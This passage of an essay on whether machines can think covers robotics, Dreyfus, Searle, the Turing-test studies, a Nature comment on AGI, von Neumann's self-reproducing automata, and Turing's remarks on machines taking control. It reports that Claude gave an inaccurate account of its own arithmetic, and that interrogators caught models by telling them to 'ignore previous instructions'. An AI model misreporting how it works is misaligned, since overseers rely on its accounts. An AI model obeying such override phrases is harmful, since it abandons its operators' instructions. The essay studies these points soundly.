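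In April 2025 Ace played under competition rules against five elite players, who had each played for more than ten years, and two professionals. It beat three of the five elite players and lost to both professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players but only one of seven against the professionals. It improved over the next year. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world.

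This is a performance skill of the sort Denning says people can't communicate to machines. The engineers didn't communicate it to Ace, which had to practise. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura had thought one of Ace's shots was impossible until he saw it, which made him believe humans could play it too.

Ace has a body, but unlike ours, it sees the table from many sides at once and never has to leave it. Humanoid robots rely on similar help. Twelve teams entered the table tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) notes that the robots had no built-in vision and depended on ten cameras mounted around the table.

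Housework is a better test of general dexterity, because the objects and the order of the steps keep changing. For a competition in 2025, researchers at Stanford set 50 household tasks for a simulated two-armed robot and supplied 10,000 demonstrations by people steering it. The winning entry scored 26 per cent, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Robots do better when they can practise a few tasks on real equipment. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could fold laundry in people's homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. By the company's own figures, learning from their own attempts had more than doubled the robots' speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. But a robot that can make espresso still can't cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, as most adults can.

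### How Dreyfus's predictions turned out

Most of what Dreyfus placed beyond digital computers in 1965 is now routine for them. Programs translate ordinary language well enough for daily use. In 2014 Google researchers reported a neural network that read the hardest distorted letters in Google's security tests, which were meant to keep programs out, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best go players in the world, in 2016. Dreyfus had said that progress in these areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Neural networks work differently from the programs he criticised, but they run on digital computers, so their success still counts against his claim.

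Dreyfus was right about the research of his own time. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Cyc never became a general stock of common sense, and the systems that overcame the problem of relevance did so by learning, not by following rules that experts had written. Deep Blue also supports Dreyfus's view that people don't play chess by searching through huge numbers of moves, though it shows that a machine can win that way.

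His claim about bodies is only partly refuted. Language models have no bodies and still acquired much of what he thought required a human life, but they learned it from the writings of billions of people who had bodies. Machines remain much further behind in handling unfamiliar objects and judging what can physically happen, where written accounts help least.

### What would settle it

The clearest support for the critics would be a skill that people learn readily and machines never do, however much experience they get. Researchers could choose a skill in advance, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, then train robots on ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much practice and record the failures. If failures kept falling, the robots would only need more practice. Researchers would have to test several quite different learning methods because, as Papert said, a single method that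 stalls proves little. If failures levelled off far above the human rate for all of them, Dreyfus and Denning would have the evidence they now lack.

Nobody has run such a test on the necessary scale, because experience of this kind is expensive. Engineers could train language models on text that already existed, but someone has to build robots and supervise every hour they spend handling pans. Machines also need far more experience than people do. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while engineers train large language models on trillions. If robots learn as slowly, the cost of practice may be the obstacle, even if a machine could learn the skill.

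A separate comparison could test Dreyfus's claim that a body matters. Researchers could give one system only text and video, let another also move and touch things, and ask both to predict what will happen in physical situations new to them. If the first system did as well as people, that would show that understanding the physical world doesn't require a body. If only the second did, Dreyfus would have been right, and engineers would need to give machines bodies.

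## Whether behaving like a thinker is thinking

A robot that could cook dinner in any kitchen would meet Dreyfus and Denning's objections, but other critics would still deny that it was thinking. They hold that a machine could do everything people do without having a mind. Geoffrey Jefferson, the Manchester neurosurgeon, made this objection in a London lecture on 9 June 1949. Turing called it the argument from consciousness.

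### Jefferson's sonnet

Jefferson said he would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto from its own thoughts and feelings, not by "the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. It could only signal such feelings artificially, which he called an easy contrivance.

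Two days later *The Times* printed a reply from Turing. He didn't think one could draw the line even at sonnets, though he found the comparison a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet.

Machines can now write sonnets. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh asked 1,634 people to tell poems by ten well-known poets from imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The participants were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) asks whether ChatGPT's ability to produce a sonnet on demand makes it intelligent. Jefferson would have said no, however good the sonnet, because he cared about what caused it.

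Turing replied in 1950 that, on the strictest reading of Jefferson's view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. The same standard would apply to other people, which leads to solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. Turing remarked that people avoid arguing endlessly about this by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He believed that most supporters of the argument from consciousness would abandon it rather than accept solipsism.

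He also described how one might examine the poet. Teachers use oral examinations to discover whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and Turing pointed out that such an examination is the imitation game with one player left out. His examiner asks a machine whether "a spring day" would work as well in its line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Dickens's genial Mr Pickwick reminds people of Christmas, which is a winter's day. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could consistently answer like this.

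An examination like this can show whether a student understands a poem, but it is a poor test of whether anyone feels grief. Jefferson can also doubt that a machine thinks without doubting that other people do. We have more evidence of other people's feelings than their conversation. They have brains like ours, share our ancestors, and cried long before they learned the word "sad". A machine that has learned from millions of human descriptions of grief will describe grief well whether or not it feels any. Turing showed that it's unfair to demand certainty about machines when we do without it for people, but he did not show that the same words are as good evidence of feeling in a machine as in a person.

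Turing acknowledged, as his critics sometimes fail to notice, that there was a mystery about consciousness, and he saw something of a paradox in any attempt to locate it. But he denied that people had to solve such mysteries before answering his question. He was right if the question is how well a machine can perform. Whether performing well also shows that the machine *thinks* depends on whether thinking requires consciousness, and Turing never argued that it doesn't.

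### Definition, test or thought experiment

Readers still disagree about the purpose of the imitation game. If it defines thinking, a machine that plays it well thinks by definition. If it is a test, success is evidence of thought, but other evidence might outweigh it. If it is a thought experiment, it was meant to change how people reason about machines, and playing it may prove very little.

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, the latter of whom had recently coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote of "the Turing definition of thinking". They liked it because it avoided metaphysical notions such as consciousness and the ego. But Turing had refused to define thinking in his 1952 broadcast, and treating the imitation game as a definition fits badly with his admission that a machine might think and still lose. In 1976 the American philosopher James Moor proposed treating success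 in the game as inductive evidence of thinking. We infer from other people's behaviour that they think, but we would change our minds about someone if we opened his head and found a radio receiver.

Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues for the third reading. Turing keeps changing the conditions of the game in his paper. First a man imitates a woman, then a machine takes the man's place, then one machine imitates another, and finally a machine imitates a man. Gonçalves compares this with a method described by the physicist Ernst Mach. We imagine a stone falling to the ground, then falling from higher and higher, until it is as far away as the Moon. It never seems likely that the Earth would suddenly stop attracting the stone at some height, so we come to see the Moon as a very large falling stone. Turing's readers already accepted that a man can pass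 for a woman and that a universal machine can imitate other machines. By varying the players, he invited them to accept that a machine could imitate a person.

Gonçalves also traces details of the game to Turing's opponents. In the 1949 lecture, Jefferson mocked the mechanical tortoises built by the physiologist Grey Walter. A credulous person might take one for a tortoise, he said, but a real tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Gonçalves thinks the 1950 game, unlike Turing's other tests, has a second player because putting a genuine creature beside an artificial one exposes the fake. Turing had earlier preferred chess. He chose conversation instead because Polanyi had dismissed chess as evidence in October 1949, arguing that people can specify its rules, and Jefferson had singled out speech as the mark of human intelligence.

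This history is persuasive, and it explains why a mathematician would design such an odd experiment. Gonçalves goes too far when he adds that nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test, on the grounds that a valid player can't be specially prepared for the game. Turing wrote of "preparing our machine for its part in the imitation game", and he expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. He also wrote that only carrying out the experiment could give his forecast satisfactory support. No computer could have played in 1950, so it had to be a thought experiment then, but he clearly expected people to run it one day.

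In 1951 Turing wrote to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley that nobody would ever make a man by programming a computer, and that the result would be "another species of the thinking genus". On that view, success in the game is a reason to class machines and people together as thinkers, though it doesn't make a machine the same as a person. A critic can give reasons against classing them together.

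### A conversation from a list

Shannon and McCarthy gave one reason to doubt that behaving like a thinker is thinking. In principle, they wrote, someone could build a machine that stores a reply to everything that might be said to it, for every possible earlier conversation, and merely looks up each reply in a dictionary. With a suitable dictionary, the machine would satisfy Turing's definition, but it wouldn't be doing what people ordinarily mean by thinking.

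The American philosopher Ned Block worked out the details in 1981. Suppose the game lasts an hour. Programmers write down every conversation that could be typed in that time and in which one side's replies all make sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types its second line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth, and so on. The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block said that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

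No one could build this machine. Suppose an interrogator types 100 words, and about ten words could sensibly come next at each point. The list would need entries for 10<sup>100</sup> interrogations, so it wouldn't fit into the universe, just as von Neumann's network with a neuron for every picture wouldn't. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has argued that the objection therefore fails against any test of reasonable length, since a machine that passes such a test can't have memorised its answers.

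The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He grants that the table is too big to build but calls this beside the point. In his view, if an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour at all, intelligence isn't just behaviour, and how large such a system must be remains an open question. He adds that language models show it can be much smaller than the universe.

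Maudlin is right that the table rules out a *definition* of thinking in terms of conversation. But his remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute, and the table doesn't support that assumption. LLaMa 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which is far too few to store such a table, so it can't answer a new question by looking up the complete exchange. Conversation therefore remains good evidence of something more interesting than retrieval, though the argument doesn't show what that is.

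### The Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a broader objection in 1980. He argued that no program, however well designed, could understand anything just by running. His immediate target was a group at Yale led by Roger Schank, whose programs answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger is burnt, such a program could work out that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers claimed the program understood the story.

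Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him papers covered in Chinese characters. The book tells him which characters to send back, and he recognises them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the papers contain stories and questions, and he is sending out answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand either.

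According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the papers and his records, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. A single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant.

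This answer is weaker than it looks. A universal machine can imitate another machine whose states and abilities differ from its own, and a man who follows memorised rules might likewise be running a second mind that isn't his. If asked in English, he truthfully says that he knows no Chinese, but if asked in Chinese, the system says that it does. Searle thought it absurd that anyone's head could hold a second mind like this. The idea is strange, but so is a man who can memorise such a rule book. Doing LLaMa 3.1's computations by hand, at one operation a second, he would need about 26,000 years to produce a single word. We have little reason to trust our intuitions about what such a process could produce.

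Supporters of the *robot reply* think the program fails to understand because it has no contact with what the words refer to. They would put the computer in a robot that can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle noted that this concedes that running a program is not enough for understanding, and he denied that adding a robot would help. Some of the papers the man in the room receives might come from the robot's camera, and some of the characters he sends out might move its arms, but he would not know this and would still be matching shapes. Here too Searle considers only the man. The reply also raises a separate question about language models, which have learned the word "hamburger" almost entirely from its relations to other words.

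The *brain-simulator reply* replaces the story program with one that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. It seems that anyone who denies that this system understands Chinese must also deny that the speaker does. Searle imagined the man operating a vast set of water pipes with a valve for each synapse, turning valves according to the rules until an answer comes out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because they copy only the pattern of firing and leave out the brain's power to produce mental states. He compared this power to photosynthesis, which makes sugar in a leaf but not in a computer simulation of one.

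Zenon Pylyshyn replied that same year with another thought experiment, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. On Searle's account, she would probably go on talking as before but gradually stop meaning anything by it, and no one, including her, would notice the change. Searle can accept this, but he must then credit the brain with a power that makes no difference to anything a person does, and he never identified that power.

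The Chinese room therefore doesn't show that machines can't understand. The systems reply shows only that Searle hasn't ruled out that the room understands. Block's is the stronger of the two arguments against relying on behaviour because people on both sides can accept it. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state depends on its causes and effects, can agree that a list of answers has the wrong internal organisation and still believe that a better program would have the right one.

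Both arguments start by assuming that a machine performs as well as a person. Block's machine converses sensibly for an hour, and Searle's room answers like a native speaker. Searle agreed that machines can think, since he regarded people as biological machines, and he allowed that an artificial machine might think too if it had the brain's causal powers. Someone convinced by both arguments could still expect computers to write sonnets and prove theorems as well as people do. A computer that did so would give Searle no reason to change his mind, because his argument already assumes such performance.

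### Playing the game

Until recently, programs that people took for human mostly relied on low expectations. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, turned its users' statements into questions, as a therapist might. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at the Royal Society in London. The program posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa, which excused its ignorance and clumsy English. After five minutes, ten of the 30 judges took it for a person, enough to meet the organisers' pass mark of 30 per cent. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from Turing's forecast for the year 2000, not from his criterion, which was that interrogators should be wrong as often as they are when a man and a woman play the game.

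Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported much better evidence in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first released in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The programs waited before answering so that their speed wouldn't give them away. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games.

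The researchers told some models to write like a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They told the other models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them the rules and some recent news. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, without a persona, as a second baseline. The figures show how often interrogators chose the program as the human.

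| Program | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guesses will pick the program as the human half the time. With the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa was picked significantly less often than that in either group, so both passed by the usual standard. Jones and Bergen didn't run the game between a man and a woman, which was Turing's standard. That matters little here, since a score of 50 per cent would meet his standard unless the men in that game deceived interrogators more than half the time.

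Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, but if they had been unable to tell it from a person, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. They did notice a difference, but drew the wrong conclusion from it because the model fitted their idea of a human better than the real person did. Perhaps the human participants would have been as convincing if they had also been told to pose as a shy teenager who uses a lot of slang.

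The Prolific group picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that nobody thinks understands anything, as the human 27 per cent of the time, close to the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. Some interrogators picked it because it was rude or sarcastic and they didn't think an AI would be. Reaching 30 per cent therefore can't be a good sign of thought, though GPT-4.5 has now scored far higher.

The conversations also differed from those Turing had imagined. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, and their questions tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most successful interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried this. Not knowing an answer was a good sign that a witness was human, because models can often answer more questions than a person could. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human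 Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He also thinks the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so, since they did much worse without the persona.

Jones and Bergen call it a mistake to dismiss the result because people wrote the persona. They argue that ELIZA also depends on human instructions, and that a developer could train a model to behave this way without such instructions. Their argument seems fair if the question is whether a machine *can* pass. It supports less well the claim that the model itself has the ability, because choosing how to come across is part of what a person does in the game.

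### Longer and harder games

In a second study, Jones and Bergen had 205 people play for fifteen minutes instead of five, and the typical conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 and ELIZA in 17. They did no better than chance at telling the human from either language model.

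Other researchers got the opposite result with an older model. In 2025 Sharon Temtsin, Diane Proudfoot and colleagues followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, set no time limit and had men imitate women as a benchmark. All but one of their interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine. The studies differ in the model, the instructions and the length of play, so we can't tell which of these explains the opposite results.

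Segersven and Henttonen ran the game in Finnish without a time limit in May 2026 (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail because Finnish makes up little of what models train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They described the experiment to the model and used the instructions it suggested instead of writing a persona themselves. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's.

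Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The judges' most common clue was colloquial Finnish, which they took as a sign of a human. They cited it in 23 of their assessments during the games, but only two of these were correct, as the model had usually written the colloquial answer.

This answers the complaint that models pass only in English or only with a researcher's script. The judges failed to beat chance, but 36 games are too few to rule out that they would be right about twice as often as wrong in a longer series. A model's success also depends on the subject. In an earlier game among rock climbers, Otto Segersven and Ilkka Arminen found that a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

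Nobody has yet reported a large test in which AI experts, with hours to spend and money at stake, try to identify a current model as a machine. Such a test would come closer to the contest with no questions barred, which Turing thought machines would need at least a hundred years to master.

### The announcement in *Nature*

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts the reactions to these results into three groups: people who think that language models have passed and therefore show signs of thought, people who think that they have passed without being intelligent, and people who think that they haven't passed. In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego went further than any of these and argued that human-level intelligence has arrived (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*). Eddy Keming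 Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin a computer scientist, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing tests) a linguist, and David Danks works on both philosophy and data science.

They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Because no single person can do all of these, they require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with more than superficial ability in each. They don't require perfection or a mind that works like ours. Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, sets out its three levels of evidence.

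| Level | What a system must show | Do current models show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not needed, since few people make any |

Chen and colleagues use Turing's method. They write that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that no single test is decisive.

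Much of the comment deals with objections. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 for systems that only recombine patterns in their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture, three months after the comment appeared, is good evidence against this objection, at least in mathematics.

Another objection is that AI systems have no inner model of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different, for example whether a glass would have survived a fall onto carpet. Critics on Daily Nous complained that this assumes Searle is wrong. It does, but the assumption doesn't weaken the claim if the claim is only about what AI systems can do.

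They answer the objection that intelligence requires a body by saying that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't diminish his mind. They think critics hold machines to a standard based on human bodies. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition of intelligence is itself based on human beings. If intelligence means doing what people can do, then finding your way around an unfamiliar kitchen may well count, and Hawking had learned to do that as a child. The four authors need to say which human tasks are cognitive, and why.

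They admit that models don't set their own goals, and compare them to the oracle at Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle could be intelligent, but it couldn't run a laboratory for a year, which human minds can also do.

Their answer on learning is less convincing. They say that models need far more examples than children do, but that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but learning quickly is itself a cognitive ability that nearly every child has. A model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a conversation, but it normally loses the pattern when the conversation ends. This is a shortcoming by the comment's own definition.

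Models also make things up. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories too, and assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi objected that models and people make different kinds of mistakes, and another reader objected that human experts can usually say where they are likely to be wrong. These differences matter a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on a model, but they don't show that it lacks intelligence.

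### Two black boxes

The main published reply, a letter to *Nature* titled *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), rejects the method. Alfredo Vannacci, of the University of Florence, objects that the four authors treat people and language models as black boxes to be compared by their outputs. He thinks only people are black boxes, because we got our concept of intelligence from them and have no other explanation for what they do. Engineers built language models and know how they work, by adjusting weights to predict the next piece of text. He considers this enough to explain the models' behaviour without mentioning understanding. To establish general intelligence in a machine, he argues, one would have to show that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

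No machine could ever meet that condition, because a computer's mechanism accounts for whatever it does. People would fail it too if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain, and it would be strange to conclude that people were therefore not intelligent. Turing had noticed in 1948 that we are less inclined to see intelligence in something once we can explain it, and Vannacci turns this inclination into a rule.

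He also overstates what engineers know. Training by prediction explains why a model has useful weights but not what those weights do, just as natural selection explains why people have brains that can plan but not how those brains do it. According to Johnson, Leon Bergen admits that researchers lack a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities arose.

Maudlin makes a better case for treating people and machines differently. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learned that many people had been making convincing imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, though the apples looked the same. Maudlin argues that we first know intelligence in ourselves and attribute it to others when we have reason to think they are doing something similar. Engineers have trained language models to produce the kind of text that intelligent people write, so a model's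 text is weaker evidence of intelligence than a person's, and we should take everything else we know into account.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question more than the answer, and objects that the comment moves from general intelligence to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. The objection has some merit. Chen and colleagues' evidence concerns ability, where the dispute is over which abilities to count and how well models do on them. Maudlin asks how the model produces its answers, and more conversation with the model won't settle that.

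Researchers can, however, examine what happens inside a machine. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic traced the activity inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Units associated with "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which then led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. It is hard to describe this as a chance fall of symbols, because the model had selected its rhyme in advance, as a poet might.

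The same team also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One set of units in the model estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model produced an explanation of carrying the one, the method taught in school. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often give wrong accounts of their own thinking too. But an examiner who relied on the model's explanation, as Turing's examiner relied on the poet's, would have misunderstood how it added the numbers.

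## Whether machines could surpass their makers

At the end of his 1948 lecture in Pasadena, von Neumann examined the old intuition that a maker must be more complicated than the thing it makes, and described a machine for which it is false. The intuition holds for a lathe, which is more complicated than the screws it cuts, and for a watchmaker, who is more complicated than a watch. It can lead a person to doubt that a machine could think better than its makers, even if they accept that it might think as well.

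### The maker and the made

Von Neumann began by making as convincing a case as he could for the intuition that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. An automaton that can build another must in some sense contain a complete description of it, along with the machinery to read that description and carry it out. The builder therefore seems to have everything its product has and more.

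Von Neumann used the word "complication" for the quantity that seems to decrease. He explained the word in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He had in mind the intricacy of what an object can do more than the intricacy of the object itself. He had no way to measure this, so he counted parts as a rough estimate.

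Living things contradict the intuition that a machine can only make something simpler than itself. Children are no simpler than their parents, and over long periods evolution has produced complicated organisms from much simpler ones. Von Neumann told his audience in Illinois that anyone can get into either of two states of mind within a minute, and that what seems obvious in one contradicts what seems obvious in the other. Nobody understood organisms well enough to explain the conflict, so he looked for an answer in machines that he could define completely.

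### A machine that builds itself

Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes the setting as a lake with an unlimited supply of parts floating on its surface, including switches, girders, artificial muscles, and devices that join, cut or recognise other parts. An automaton made from these parts floats among them, identifies the ones that touch it, and fastens together those it needs. It stores its instructions on a chain of girders, where an extra girder sticking out at a joint means 1 and a bare joint means 0.

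Von Neumann then described three machines:

- A, the constructor, reads an instruction and builds whatever automaton it describes.
- B, the copier, makes a second copy of any instruction.
- C, the controller, makes A build the automaton and B copy the instruction, then puts the copy into the new automaton and releases it.

Neither A nor B contradicts the intuition. A can build something bigger than itself, but it needs an instruction that is probably even bigger. B copies an instruction, but two copies of a text are no more complicated than one.

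The three machines together form a machine D. Von Neumann used E to name D with an instruction describing D inserted into it. When E runs, A follows the instruction and builds a new D, B copies the instruction, and C puts the copy into the new D. The product is another E, so the machine has reproduced itself.

The instruction in E describes only D, so the design isn't circular. Someone can design D completely before writing the instruction, and inserting the instruction doesn't change D's design. The instruction doesn't have to describe itself, which would require an endless series of descriptions, because B copies it. Each instruction therefore has two uses: A carries it out, and B copies it without regard to its meaning.

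*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) points out that living cells use their genes in the same two ways. They translate genes into proteins, and they copy the DNA without translating it. Von Neumann proposed his scheme five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

### How complication can grow

A self-reproducing machine shows that offspring need not be less complicated than their parent. To show that they can be more complicated, von Neumann added a further part, F, which can be any automaton. If someone gives D an instruction that describes D and F together, D will build an offspring that has F, though D itself does not, and every later generation will have F too. The offspring has more parts than D, but the person who wrote the instruction supplied the extra design.

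Random changes could also make the machine's descendants more capable, without a designer. A change to the working parts of D will usually stop the machine from reproducing, for example because C no longer starts A at the right moment. A change to the part of the instruction that describes D will usually make the next generation sterile. But if the change is to the part that describes F, the next generation can still reproduce, and it has a modified version, F′, which it passes on. Most such changes will make F worse or useless, but one could enable it to do more.

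Von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical level of complication can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build others at least as complicated as themselves. He said that this process, if properly arranged, "can become explosive". He guessed that the critical number of parts would be in the millions if the parts were simple, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

Copying alone requires much less complexity than von Neumann's threshold. Von Neumann noted that a growing crystal reproduces itself in a trivial sense, and in 1984 the American computer scientist Christopher Langton described a pattern of 86 squares that copies itself on a grid. Rocha therefore interprets the threshold as the level needed for evolution that can continue indefinitely through inherited changes. This interpretation fits the Illinois lectures, in which von Neumann required that a self-reproducing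 machine be able to pass on mutations.

### What follows for intelligence

Von Neumann's construction refutes the general rule that a maker must be more complicated than its product. Anyone who thinks machines can't surpass people needs another reason, one specific to intelligence.

The construction is a design on paper. At the suggestion of his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-American mathematician, von Neumann replaced the lake with an endless grid of squares, each of which could be in any of 29 states. He left this version unfinished, and Burks completed it. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, reports that the machine and its instruction would have filled about 200,000 squares. Nobody ran it on a computer until 1995, and then only in a simplified form. The design doesn't cover where the machine gets its energy, how it repairs damage, or how the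 first such machine might arise.

More complication doesn't always bring more intelligence. An airliner has millions of parts but can't hold a conversation. Von Neumann recognized this problem, and in a manuscript from 1952 and 1953 he asked whether automata could develop from simple types into complicated ones, and also from less efficient types into more efficient ones. He said he could answer only in part, because nobody had defined "efficiency" clearly enough.

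Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist, soon tested whether skill could evolve in an actual computer. In 1953 he began running experiments at night on the machine von Neumann's group had built in Princeton. His "organisms" were groups of whole numbers that could copy themselves only with one another's help. In later experiments, on an IBM computer in New York, two organisms that tried to occupy the same place had to play a simple board game for it. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that in several runs in 1960, the share of organisms that played with any skill rose over the generations. In others it didn't, and in at least one run a parasite stopped the improvement. The experiments showed that a program could develop a skill nobody had written into it, but the skill was slight and Barricelli had chosen the game.

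### Turing on being outstripped

Turing was more interested in how far machines' thinking might go than in how they might build other machines. Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles, in which a chain reaction dies out below a critical size and grows above it. If each idea leads on average to 0.9 further ideas, for example, a single idea will produce about ten in all, counting itself, before the process stops. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone will contain more than a hundred, and the number will keep growing. Turing thought animals' minds were definitely below the critical size, and he left open whether a machine could be above it.

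Turing's critical point resembles von Neumann's threshold, since in both cases a difference of degree changes the long-run outcome. But it is only an analogy. A machine that produces many ideas may produce mostly bad ones, and Turing offered no way to tell how far any machine was from the critical point.

Turing was more direct in a letter to Beatrice Worsley around June 1951, which Gonçalves published. He wrote that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what a machine and a brain can do would fail, because the difference was largely a matter of quantity. He also raised a doubt that he seldom expressed in public. A thinking machine would probably need immensely more storage than people then had, he wrote, and "possibly more than we shall ever have". Even with enough storage, they might never find the right program. If he was right that the difference is largely one of quantity, there is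 no obvious reason for machines to stop at the human level once they reach it.

In his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), given on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing asked his listeners to suppose that thinking machines were a genuine possibility. He said intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but were probably mistaken, since there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machines had started to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. So at some stage, he said, we would have to expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

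Butler, an English writer, had raised this possibility in his 1863 essay *Darwin Among the Machines*. He thought people were creating their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man" (Taipei Times, 2023). In *Erewhon* (1872), he described a country that had destroyed its machines to prevent this.

In a BBC talk of May 1951, Turing said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, we would as a species "feel greatly humbled". He said pigs or rats might also overtake us, but this would take millions of years, whereas the danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* interprets such remarks as gentle but partly serious mockery of people's fears. This seems right, since the joke about pigs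 works only if listeners take the machines more seriously than the pigs.

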